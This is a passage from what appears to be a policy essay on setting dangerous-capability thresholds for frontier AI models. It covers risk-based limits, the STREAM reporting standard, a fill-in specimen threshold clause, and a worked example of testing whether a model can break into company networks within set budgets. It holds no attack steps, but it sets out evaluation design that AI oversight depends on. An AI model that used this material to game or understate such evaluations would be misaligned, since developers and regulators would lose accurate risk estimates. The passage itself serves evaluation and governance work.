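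Wording a threshold in terms of risk gives expensive attacks the right weight. An ability that costs $1 million to use adds little to the total risk if hardly anyone can pay for it, but a lot if thousands can. Koessler and colleagues add that risk thresholds let developers measure different dangers in the same units, such as deaths or economic damage, and spend on safety accordingly.

Such estimates are still unreliable, partly because there have been few incidents to learn from, and partly because neither companies nor governments have all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about attackers. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to deliberately underestimate the risk. They suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or that companies could have a different assessor estimate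 each step of an attack, which would give each assessor less opportunity to bias the total.

A risk threshold can also help a developer set a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues advise. In the example, a limit of $100 million allows 50 break-ins a year. If the larger groups account for 12 of them, the 200 small groups can account for 38, a 19% success rate. The developer could set the capability threshold at 19% with $1,000 per network. A model that good would probably also succeed more often with $100,000, so the right figure would be somewhat lower. The calculation is rough, but it gives a reason for the number, and critics can challenge each of its assumptions.

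Separate risk limits for separate attackers also have to add up to an acceptable total. US rules for rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, such as explosive debris and toxic gas. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If a developer allowed each of five kinds of attacker the risk it considered acceptable for one, it could accept five times the risk it intended.

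### Publishing the test conditions instead

Developers could also leave their thresholds as they are and publish the resources they used in each test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for this purpose, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, and they think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

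Several of the criteria concern resources. A report should identify the type of attacker, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation techniques and the number of runs, and give results under other test conditions. One of the model answers describes a small group of novices with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000.

STREAM also asks which scores would show that a model has or lacks the ability, and whether the developer chose them before the test. In one example, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that it has the skill, so the developer has to test further.

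Disclosure takes less work than measuring a full capability curve. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can give it to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen the detail. Disclosure also doesn't commit the developer to numbers that may soon be out of date, and it lets outside experts point out a budget that looks too small.

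*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. All three had gaps, though each included useful details that the others lacked. *Evaluation Cards*, which tracks more than 100,000 published results, reports that different sources use incompatible formats and leave out information that readers need to interpret a score.

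Independent testers can disclose their limits too. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses models for biological risks, commits to reporting its scaffolds, tools and settings, and how long it had access to the model. It also commits to explaining how any shortage of these resources might have changed its judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends describing the main methods behind biological evaluations.

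But disclosure doesn't determine how much testing is enough. STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues note that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can still meet the standard. In the network example, one developer could test with $1,000 per network and another with $100,000, and they could reach opposite verdicts on the same model even if both published every detail. Readers would know why the verdicts differed, but the threshold wouldn't require either developer to change its verdict.

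### A specimen clause

The following clause combines numerical limits with a rule for uncertain results, and leaves the values blank:

> A model is above this threshold if, after ____ (person-weeks, skills and fine-tuning budget) of elicitation work, a user could use it to achieve ____ (the harmful result) against at least ____ per cent of ____ (a defined set of targets) within the following limits. For each target, the user may spend up to ____ US dollars at ____ (date) prices, make up to ____ attempts and take up to ____ days, running at most ____ copies at once. The developer must treat the model as above the threshold unless tests under these conditions show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its success rate is below that percentage. The developer may also treat the model as above the threshold for any other reason.

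The table fills in the blanks for two threats. The values are illustrative, and the 5% limit and three months of preparation for research come from the AI Futures Project. For research, the "targets" are projects the company's staff have already completed.

| Blank | One professional attacking company networks | A developer automating its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10,000 per network, at January 2027 prices | 5% of the company's compute |
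| Attempts | 50 per network | no limit |
| Copies | 2 | as many as the budget allows |
| Effort | two engineers for four weeks, without fine-tuning | the company's best tools, after three months of preparation |
| Time | 21 days per network | as long as the staff took |
| Success rate | 50% of networks | 90% of past projects |

To apply the network version, an evaluator chooses the networks and records the protocol before seeing any results. Two engineers then spend four weeks improving the scaffold on a separate set of practice networks. If the score is still rising quickly when the four weeks end, the evaluator should report that, because a real attacker might keep improving the scaffold.

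Next, the evaluator converts the budget into tokens. At the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy, $10,000 buys about 4.4 billion tokens, or 87 million for each of 50 attempts. The clause allows "at most" 50, so the evaluator can use fewer, longer attempts if those worked better on the practice networks.

Testing of a network ends when the evaluator reaches any one of the limits. If each attempt cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, as that median run did, the budget would allow 59 attempts and two copies could complete 64 in three weeks, so the evaluator would reach the limit of 50 attempts first. That limit suits attacks on live networks, but it would make sense to remove it for an attacker who can rehearse on her own copy of the software.

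The evaluator then counts the networks that the model broke into. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's true success rate is below 50% only if it broke into at most five of 20 networks, or at most 41 of 100. The hypothetical model breaks into 35% of networks on this budget, or about seven out of 20, so the developer would have to treat it as above the threshold even though its measured score is well below 50%.

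If the developer thinks this verdict is wrong, it can test 80 more networks for up to $800,000. With 35 successes out of 100, the model would be below the threshold. The developer can pay for better evidence or apply the safeguards, but it can't use a small test as a reason to do neither.
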